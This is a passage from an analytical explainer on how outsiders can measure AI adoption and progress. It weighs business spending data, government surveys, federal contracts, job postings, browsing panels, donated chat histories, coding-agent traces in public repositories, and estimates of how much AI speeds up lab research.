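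Finding the chips still wouldn't reveal what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart think a training run would be difficult to identify from power use alone if the operator wanted to disguise it, though temporary access to the code might help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements. Its main proposals are security features built into chips, devices that monitor chips from inside the data centre, and information from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Staff could start reporting violations fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress on them.

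## What employers pay for, procure and hire for

Chip and electricity data show how much AI the world could be running, but not who uses it. Employers' spending on AI tools, survey answers, public contracts and job advertisements are better evidence of that. The resulting figures can look contradictory. Estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in late 2026 were either about a quarter or well over half, depending on who measured it.

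### Why the adoption figures differ

The higher figure comes from Ramp, which processes companies' card and bill payments and counts how many of its customers pay for AI. The lower one comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Gallup surveys employees. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives Gallup's results for the third quarter of 2026.

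Two other surveys help explain the differences. Adults answer questions about generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, which *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes. Executives answer the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares its results with those of the other surveys.

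| Source | What it counts | What qualifies as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Businesses that use Ramp | Any payment for AI that month | 56.8% (October 2026 update) |
| Census Bureau | US businesses, each counted equally | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | about 25% (late 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% (third quarter of 2026) |
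| Gallup | Employees | Daily use at work | 16% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Use of generative AI for work | 45.2% (May 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by number of employees | Use of AI by the firm | 78% (November 2025) |

The rate of AI adoption a survey finds depends on whether it counts firms or people. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine employ 10 people each and don't use AI. The tenth employs 410 people, 100 of whom use AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, 82% of workers are employed by a firm that does, and 20% of workers use it themselves. Allen notes that in the United States, about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ over half of all workers. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees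 Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer.

Allen thinks that differences in samples and units explain most of the gap between the surveys, but a later Census study suggests that they leave a lot unexplained. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. Even the weighted figure is 46 points below the 78% from the executives' survey. Other possible reasons Allen gives include that people answering the Census survey may think that only substantial use counts, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

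A firm and its staff can also give different answers about whether they use AI. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, including some that hadn't adopted it.

Gallup's 53% includes people who used a chatbot at work only a few times a year. Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that in the third quarter of 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. Over the next year, the share using it at least a few times a year rose by about a sixth, while the share using it daily rose by more than half. Even frequent users may not spend long using it. Nordqvist reports that generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours in May 2026, although nearly half of workers used it.

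### How a new question changed the Census series

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The jump came from the new wording rather than a sudden rise in AI purchases, because the old question had missed uses such as marketing and accounting.

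Ignoring the change in wording leads to an overestimate of growth. The Census rate rose from about 7% in early 2025 to about 25% in late 2026, an apparent 3.6-fold increase. If the new question would have raised the early figure in the same proportion, to about 12%, the rate only doubled. This correction is rough because the effect varied by industry. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the wording changed.

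Even the new question may miss a lot of AI use. European surveys list eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition, and ask whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed calculated that if American firms followed the European pattern, a 10% rate of AI use in production would imply a rate of about 45% for all purposes, far above the measured 17%. A manager might not think of software that reads invoices as AI until a survey mentions it. But the calculation assumes that American firms use AI for the same mix of purposes as European ones.

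In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, welcomes the new question but mentions that a Census economist had opposed it because its results could not be compared directly with earlier ones. Asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a few months would have made the two series easier to connect.

The old wording explains little of the disagreement with Ramp. In March 2026, four months after the wording changed, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put adoption at 50.4%, while the government's figure was 18.9%.

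### From receipts to an adoption rate

Ramp measures AI adoption using the card payments, invoices and bank transfers of more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software identifies AI products from the merchant's name and the items on each receipt or bill. The adoption rate is the share of businesses that paid any amount for an AI product in a given month. A rate of 56.8% means that about 48,000 of the 85,000 businesses were paying for AI.

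The method misses free tools and AI that employees pay for themselves. It also undercounts AI that comes with other software. Ramp found only 4.3% of its customers paying for Google's AI in December 2025 but warned that many probably had Gemini through their Google Workspace plans. On the other hand, a large company can count as an adopter if it pays for just one employee's subscription.

The bigger problem is that Ramp's customers aren't typical businesses. Ramp (2025) calls it a "fair criticism" that companies using its AI-oriented platform are more likely to buy AI. Having too many software companies in the sample can't fully explain the gap, because it is just as clear within industries.

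| Industry | Ramp, September 2026 (%) | Census Bureau, early May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7 | 33.9 |
| Retail | 49.9 | about 14 |

The four months between the two measurements account for only a little of this, since Ramp's overall rate rose by 12.1 points in a full year.

Ramp's customer base has also grown, from about 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 to more than 85,000. If the new customers use AI more than the old ones, the adoption rate will rise even if no business changes its behaviour. Ramp could check for this by following a fixed group of businesses. It could also describe its results more carefully. The spring report says that over half of US businesses pay for AI, but the data covers only Ramp's customers.

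In April 2026 the index showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time, with 34.4% of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who objected that big customers don't pay by credit card. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* quotes a harsher criticism, which likened the index to estimating global lemon sales from a child's lemonade stand. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting the figures, and Ramp counts invoices and bank transfers as well as card payments. But many large enterprises may not use Ramp at all. The index also counts a $20 subscription and a multimillion-dollar contract equally, so it can't show which company earns more from businesses.

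### Measuring spending instead of counting adopters

In 2026 Ramp shifted its focus from how many businesses buy AI to how much they spend per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* justifies this by saying that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own data doesn't support that, because at 12.1 percentage points a year, the share would take more than three and a half years to rise from September's 55.9% to 100%.

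A better reason for the change is that a count of adopters gives equal weight to businesses that spend very different amounts on AI. According to Ramp, the median business paying for AI in September 2026 spent $15.70 per employee per month. Among the top 1%, the median was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much.

High spending doesn't necessarily mean that employees use AI heavily. TechInformed reports that Ramp counts payments for API tokens and rented computing, as well as subscriptions, as AI spending. A ten-person startup that sells a chatbot built on Claude could therefore have a large bill per employee, most of it for answering customers' questions.

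Spending can also understate growth in use when prices fall. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, 2026, spending on tokens rose by 8.9% while the number of tokens rose by 37.1%, so the average price fell by about 21%. These figures come from customers that use Ramp's tool for managing token spending, and Ramp says they aren't representative of all AI spending on its platform. In the same data, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in four weeks, which could easily reflect a few large customers rather than the whole market.

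Ramp sells software for controlling costs, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The spring report calls AI "the fastest-growing, most under-managed spend category". Surveys could provide a check on Ramp's figures. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked firms how much they spent on AI, including hardware, training and support staff. This definition is broader than Ramp's, so it should produce a higher figure for the same firm.

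### What government contracts show

Governments publish much of their spending. A US federal contract record typically lists the agency, supplier, value, dates and a short description of the work. Falsifying a record would be risky for the agency and the supplier, but the figures are easy to misread.

On June 16, 2025, for example, the Defense Department's daily list of contracts included an award to OpenAI Public Sector LLC for prototypes of frontier AI for military and office work. The listed value was $200 million, with completion expected in July 2026, but the department committed just under $2 million when it made the award. Counting the listed value as spending would have overstated what the government had bought by then about a hundredfold. The notice also doesn't include the number of people who would use the system or any information on how well it worked.

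Other purchases are harder to find. An agency may buy AI as part of an office software package, or through a reseller, and then the record names the reseller. Classified contracts don't appear at all. Prices can also mislead. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced that each federal agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, so a $1 purchase could cover thousands of users or none.

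Agencies' inventories of AI uses can fill some of these gaps. Most federal agencies have to publish a yearly list of their AI uses that gives each system's purpose and whether it is in development or in operation. The inventories can include tools that an agency built itself or got with other software. But the Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses, so outsiders can't look up what became of OpenAI's prototypes. Comparing contracts with inventories is more useful for civilian agencies. If a contract has no matching entry, staff may never have used the product, or the agency may have left it out of the inventory.

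### Vacancies at AI companies

AI companies keep their plans secret but have to describe jobs to applicants. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in March 2026. OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing its own chips, and Anthropic had none. Another 15 roles at OpenAI were for a consumer device. One of those postings mentioned imaging for a battery-powered portable product, which suggests the device will have a camera.

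Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These percentages don't show how the companies divide their existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 vacancies may already be large or may not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

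Job postings can also help analysts find data centres. Epoch AI found a DeepSeek vacancy for data-centre operations in Inner Mongolia, which gives satellite analysts a region to search but doesn't show how big the site is or who owns it. It also found a vacancy at Moonshot, another Chinese developer, that mentioned combining rented cloud computing with the company's own facilities.

### Vacancies as evidence of adoption

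Job postings also provide some evidence of AI use by employers outside the AI industry. The Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its postings mentions AI. By that measure, adoption rose from about 2% of firms in 2018 to 5.7% in November 2025. This is well below the Census figure because most firms that use AI don't mention it in their postings.

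Indeed found that among the 1% of firms with the most job postings, half had adopted AI, compared with 1.3% of the smallest third. Counting a firm as an adopter if any of its postings mentions AI exaggerates this difference. If 2% of postings mentioned AI at random, a firm with one posting would have a 2% chance of counting as an adopter, while a firm with 100 would have an 87% chance. The mentions are actually concentrated in certain firms, which weakens the effect. Comparing the share of postings that mention AI would avoid the problem.

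### Has AI reduced hiring?

Researchers also use job vacancies to look for signs that AI has displaced work. Three studies from the Federal Reserve system reached different conclusions, though all used data from Lightcast, which collects job postings from across the internet.

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no sign that firms or industries that had adopted more AI posted fewer jobs. They followed about 1.05 million firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and measured a firm's adoption by the share of its earlier postings that asked for AI skills. Even if the whole relationship were causal, which they don't claim, adoption would have raised postings in 2025 by only 0.04% to 0.13%. They counted total postings, so they could miss changes in the kinds of jobs posted, such as a firm replacing ten vacancies for writers with ten for electricians.

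The other two studies compared occupations using Anthropic's measure of how exposed each one is to AI, which is based partly on the tasks people use Claude to automate. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith found that AI had reduced demand for the more exposed jobs in Texas. Of two occupations in the same industry, the one whose share of automatable tasks was 10 percentage points higher had about 8% fewer postings by early 2025, relative to the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimate that AI reduced total online postings in the state by 2.6% in 2025.

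The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found that job postings for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to those for other occupations in the United States too, but the decline began before ChatGPT came out. The gap stopped growing after 2023, even though AI was improving and spreading. Postings for junior jobs in the exposed occupations didn't fall faster than those for senior ones. The New York Fed concludes that AI isn't the main cause of the hiring slowdown.

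The main disagreement is therefore about what would have happened without AI. If exposed occupations were already losing ground in 2022, some of the 8% decline in Texas would probably have happened anyway. Dodini and Smith made their comparison within industries, which rules out the explanation that the technology industry as a whole hired less, and they got similar results for the whole country. The New York study controls for lasting differences between occupations and for national trends, but it doesn't describe a comparison within industries. Running both methods on the same postings from 2018 onwards would help settle the question.

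Both results also depend on Anthropic's data. If people use Claude for a different mix of work than they use other AI products for, the measure may rank some occupations wrongly, and two studies that agree could both contain that error.

Studies of employment also disagree. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for "GenAI integrators", people hired to introduce the technology, and concluded that AI reduces demand for junior workers in particular. Ramp reports that hiring grew by 10.2% at the firms that adopted AI most heavily and by 12.0% for entry-level jobs. Fast-growing firms may buy more AI and also hire more people, so Ramp's figures alone don't establish that AI creates jobs.

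### Vacancies that don't exist

Some advertised jobs are "ghost jobs", which nobody intends to fill. Jobmentis' *Ghost jobs* cites a 2025 report by the recruitment software company Greenhouse, which found that 18% to 22% of postings each quarter never lead to a hire. Not all of these are ghost jobs, since an employer may fail to find anyone or lose its budget. In a survey described by Fortune (2026), 81% of recruiters said their employer posted ghost jobs. Nearly a quarter said such postings helped the company look as if it hadn't frozen hiring.

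Ghost jobs don't affect trends if their share of postings stays constant. But SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, cites a finding by the data company Revelio Labs that hires per posting have halved since 2019. If, for example, 100 postings led to 80 hires then and 40 now, a researcher who counted only postings would see no change, although hiring had fallen by half. Comparisons between occupations are safer, unless ghost jobs have become more common in some than in others.

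An employer may advertise one job on several sites or repost it every month, and software that fails to match the copies will count the job more than once. Researchers can reduce these errors by removing near-identical postings and checking the rest against payroll records.

### Which figures a company could move cheaply

An AI company could influence Ramp's AI adoption rate fairly cheaply. Raising it by one point takes about 850 more paying businesses, and because Ramp sets no minimum payment, a $1 trial would count. The company doesn't know which businesses use Ramp, so it would have to offer the trial widely, but many companies run such promotions anyway. Spending per employee is harder to raise because customers have to spend more. A vendor could also lower its measured adoption by accident if it started giving its AI away with other software.

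The Census and Gallup surveys are harder to target, since a company can't easily find out who will be asked. It could still change the answers by adding an AI button to software that millions of people already use, or by relabelling an old feature as AI. Questions about daily use or hours worked with AI are less vulnerable to this.

Job postings are the easiest to manipulate. An AI company could advertise a few chip-design jobs to worry its suppliers, and an ordinary employer counts as an adopter on Indeed's measure with just one posting that mentions AI. Outsiders can look for signs of manipulation by tracking whether the jobs stay open for months or disappear, and whether anyone announces having taken them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings, which preserves advertisements after the companies take them down.

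## Observing use through browsing panels, donated chats and code repositories

Payments and job postings show that employers are buying AI or planning to, but not what people do with it. Researchers can learn more about that from user-side telemetry, meaning records of AI use collected from users' devices, accounts or payments rather than from the AI company. They can pay households to share their web browsing, ask people to donate their chat histories, or search public software projects for traces left by AI tools.

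### From web requests to conversations

The measurement firm Comscore recruits American households to install a program that records the web addresses their computers request, in exchange for incentives such as free software. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used these records to track the spread of ChatGPT Search, which lets ChatGPT search the web. The study's main panel contained the 45,386 households that loaded at least four web pages in every month from October 2024 to July 2025.

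Opening a single page makes a browser request images, scripts and data too, so Shi and colleagues counted a visit only when a request loaded an actual web page. Because one ChatGPT conversation can still produce many page loads, they counted conversations by looking for background requests whose address contained a conversation's unique identifier. They grouped loads of the same conversation into one session unless more than an hour passed between them. Someone who opens a conversation at 9:00, reloads it at 9:10 and returns at 11:00 may generate hundreds of requests, but they count as one conversation and two sessions.

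Comscore's full sample of about 168,000 to 238,000 active households a month produced 263,008 conversations and 409,133 sessions. Shortening the one-hour limit to 30 minutes gives only 4.9% more sessions. The definition of a user matters much more. In the main panel, 20.9% of households opened a ChatGPT page at least once in the ten months, but only 11.6% loaded a conversation while logged in.

The share of households in the full sample using ChatGPT each month rose from 4.6% to a peak of about 7.9%. The number of sessions per household tripled, and about two-thirds of that growth came from households new to ChatGPT rather than heavier use.

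Browsing panels also show what people do elsewhere on the web, which an AI company can't easily learn from its own logs. Between 20 and 30 weeks after households started using ChatGPT, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts in February 2025, existing users as a group didn't detectably cut their other searches, although those who had searched least cut theirs by about 36%.

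OpenAI could unintentionally make this kind of measurement harder by redesigning ChatGPT's site. Shi and colleagues worked out what ChatGPT's requests mean partly from unofficial descriptions, and a redesign could change the requests without notice.

### Scaling a panel up to a population

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used earlier Comscore data and found that 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer by the end of 2024, up from 9.3% a year before. Their sample wasn't typical of the country, so they gave more weight to the kinds of household it had too few of. People aged 45 to 54 headed 39% of the sampled households, compared with 18% of all American households that use the internet.

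The table shows how weighting works. The shares come from their comparison with census data, but the rates of ChatGPT use are invented.

| Age of head of household | Share of panel | Share of internet-using households | Assumed ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 31.0% | 38.7% | 25% |
| 45 to 64 | 55.3% | 36.3% | 15% |
| 65 and over | 13.5% | 24.9% | 5% |

Multiplying each rate by the group's share of the panel and adding the results gives 16.7%. Using the population shares instead gives 16.4%. The correction is small here because the panel has too few young households and too few old ones, and the two errors nearly cancel.

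In a country with 100 million such households, 16.4% is 16.4 million. With 45,000 households in the panel, the sampling error in that total would typically be no more than about 0.3 million either way, or slightly more after weighting.

Phones are a much bigger problem, because the panel covers only computers. The panel data can't show what share of the households that use ChatGPT do so only on phones or at work. If the share is 40%, the true total is 16.4 / 0.6, or 27.3 million. If it is 60%, the total is 41 million.

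Converting households to users requires another assumption. If an average of 1.5 people use ChatGPT in each of the 27.3 million households, there are 41 million users. OpenAI would see two people who share an account as one user, and could see someone with separate work and home accounts as two. The panel misses programs that send questions through an API, because they never open a web page, but it might count an AI agent that operates a browser on a home computer as a person. Comscore tries to filter out non-human visits.

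### Checking OpenAI's user counts

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The Comscore studies can't confirm or refute this, because they cover only American home computers, while OpenAI's total covers all devices worldwide. A monthly reach of 7.9% in the panel would be just as consistent with 800 million weekly users.

Surveys can capture some of the use that the panel misses. Blank and colleagues cite a Pew Research survey from February 2024 in which 23% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT, about two and a half times the panel's figure for households a few weeks earlier. Some of the difference must come from use on phones and work computers.

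Narrower claims can be just as hard to check. In November 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. Shi and colleagues note that the news report didn't give a source for the Google figure. They couldn't check the claim with their own data, which doesn't show which conversations involved a web search.

### Donated chat histories

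Comscore's records don't include what people type into ChatGPT. The GDPR, the European data-protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and they can share it with researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. Participants requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded it to the researchers' website. They received $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files.

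The donations contained about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%. Over that period, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Because participants donated past chats, most of them probably hadn't expected researchers to read what they wrote. People who use a chatbot that openly collects conversations for research may be more guarded.

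The results describe only committed users, because participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. In WildChat, a public collection of chats from a separate chatbot service, only 837 of 2.6 million users would have qualified. Donors can also delete embarrassing chats before requesting their data.

Donated chats can correct people's own accounts of how they use AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT to help with the studies they are paid to complete. The researchers matched the times of chats from 408 weekly ChatGPT users with 712,930 study submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, but 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once.

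In a separate survey of Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly admitted to ever having used AI on a study. About 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly, so even if everyone who admitted it was a weekly user, the rate among weekly users would be only about 18%. The two samples differ in other ways, but the gap between 18% and 68% suggests that many people forget or hide such use.

### Are donors different from other users?

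People who agree to share their chats may use AI differently from those who refuse. Sehgal and colleagues tested a version of this by asking 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories for an earlier study to share their Prolific work records as well. The 425 who did had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who didn't. Both groups sent a median of 1.18 messages a day.

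This is reassuring about the second request, but it can't show how people who refuse to donate chats differ, because all 767 had already donated theirs. In the earlier study, only 27% of the 2,884 eligible participants completed it and handed over their histories. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about an illness or a client's confidential business has good reason to drop out when asked for their history. A better test would ask people who refuse to donate their chats for just a daily count of their messages, which reveals much less, and compare it with the donors' count.

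A signed consent form may also not make clear how the data will be used, or cover everyone the data describes. Sehgal and colleagues' second consent form said that they might connect responses to "prior research records", but didn't specifically mention the ChatGPT histories. Karnam and colleagues explained the risks of donating, didn't collect the file with names and email addresses, and promised to delete the data within three years of finishing the project. Even so, the chats may describe friends, patients or colleagues who never agreed to take part. Browsing panels raise a similar problem when several people use one computer.

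### Traffic through routing services

Some developers reach AI models through a routing service, which passes each request to the model the developer chooses. One of these services, OpenRouter, publishes how many tokens each model handles on its platform. These counts can show within days whether developers are switching to a new model.

A model's share of a router's traffic may be very different from its share of the market. A large company that buys directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in the data, while developers who compare cheap models probably appear too often. Counting tokens also inflates the share of models that write at length. A model that handles 30 billion tokens seems three times as popular as one that handles 10 billion, but if it uses three times as many tokens per request, both handled the same number of requests. An AI company could also raise its share by making a model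 free on the router for a few weeks.

### Marks that AI tools leave in code

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, which stores a history of saved changes called commits. Some AI coding agents list themselves as a commit's co-author or use their own accounts. Others leave only an instruction file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads when it starts work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for such marks in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share at 15% to 19% four months earlier.

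How much work researchers credit to each coding agent depends heavily on where they look. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code by autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

| Agent | Pull requests, to July 2025 | Commits, to autumn 2025 |
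|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex comes first by pull requests and almost last by commits. It usually submits its work as a pull request, and maintainers often squash its commits into one when they accept the request, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code tends to commit directly. Anyone who compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools using only one of these columns would misjudge their popularity.

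Searches for marks can also produce false matches. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) attributed commits to agents if the author or co-author field contained "claude", so it would also count commits by any human programmer named Claude.

A bigger problem is that some AI work leaves no mark. Robbes and colleagues point out that users can switch off the marks in commits. An AI company could therefore change its apparent share by changing the default setting. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for marks in *Who is using AI to code?* by training a program to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. They applied it to over 30 million commits and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Such a program can mistake tidy human code for AI-written code, and it may need retraining as models' style changes.

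None of these methods covers private repositories, where AI companies keep most of their own code. Public commits carry programmers' names and email addresses, and researchers rarely ask those programmers for consent.

### More code, but few more releases

Commit counts measure activity, which can grow much faster than the supply of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. They compared each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone.

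| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148.3 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | not estimated | 30.5 |

The study's headline figures, a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases, are the rounded sums in the last column. Each sum combines effects on different groups of developers, some from 2022 and others from 2025, so no single group showed the whole increase. In the first two columns too, the effect on releases is less than a third of the effect on commits.

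Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. The effect on releases also grew gradually, so 30 weeks may be too short to capture all of it. Developers might adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI features. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker but showed no lasting rise after they subscribed to GitHub Pro. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109% increase from interactive agents.

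More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. These results only go up to spring 2026, so they don't cover the stronger models released since.

The study isn't fully independent of the industry because it relies partly on confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the Copilot coding tools. Outsiders therefore can't repeat all of it. According to those records, only 24.2% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025 were visible in public repositories.

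### Would maintainers accept the code?

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified, based on reviews by only four maintainers of three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%.

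Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models.

AI-written code that gets into a project seems to last. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. People had often checked and corrected the AI-written code before committing it, so this finding is consistent with METR's result.

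## What the public still learns only from the labs

Outsiders can't tell from public code how much AI helps the companies build their next models, and several other important quantities are hard to measure from outside.

| Quantity | What outsiders can observe | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of unreleased models | Published discoveries, which set a lower bound | Test scores for every internal model |
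| Training compute | Rough totals of a developer's chips and power | How many chips trained each model, for how long and how efficiently |
| Algorithmic gains | How capable released models are and what they cost to use | How much computing each new method saves |
| Use of AI inside the company | Job postings and remarks by staff | Which tasks staff hand to AI and who checks the results |
| Effect of AI on the pace of research | Release dates and public scores | Internal results and experiments, though even the company can only estimate the effect |

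Not knowing how much computing a company used makes it harder to estimate how much its methods improved, and vice versa. Researchers say a method has a "compute multiplier" of two if it reaches the same ability with half the computing. If a new model performs as if it had ten times the effective compute of the last one, the company might have used five times as many operations and methods twice as good, or twice as many operations and methods five times as good. An outsider who knows neither number can't tell which.

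### Why the pace of research matters most

The last row of the table, on how much AI speeds up research, matters most for forecasts because the speedup can compound. If AI doesn't speed up research, the next two years will bring two years of progress at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and it then stays constant, they will bring four years' worth, and if the pace doubles again after the first year, six. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

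How much AI contributes to a company's own research is also the hardest thing to measure, because it requires a comparison with how the same research would have gone without AI. Researchers have tried to work around this by looking at how much code staff produce, running experiments on programmers, asking people for their own estimates, and checking whether models are improving faster.

### Eight times as much code

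Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools began writing much of their code. Anthropic warned that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

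Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that even so, the figure probably implies that individual researchers were getting more than twice as much done. Kwa was giving a personal opinion that others at METR dispute. The simplest version of the argument treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking and designing experiments:

U = M^β

Here U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code.

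It also assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, which measures how easily researchers can do more of one in place of the other. When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more ideas to test. Kwa tried a range of values and found that the result hardly changed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in total output |
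|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column stays nearly constant because two effects offset each other. In the first row, researchers now spend most of their time on work other than coding, so AI must have made each remaining hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times as much code. In the third row, they code most of the day, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The effects cancel almost exactly by mathematical coincidence when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and would cancel less closely if the increase were very different.

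The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was about the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The formula gives 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. The result exceeds two only if coding took up more than a third of their time.

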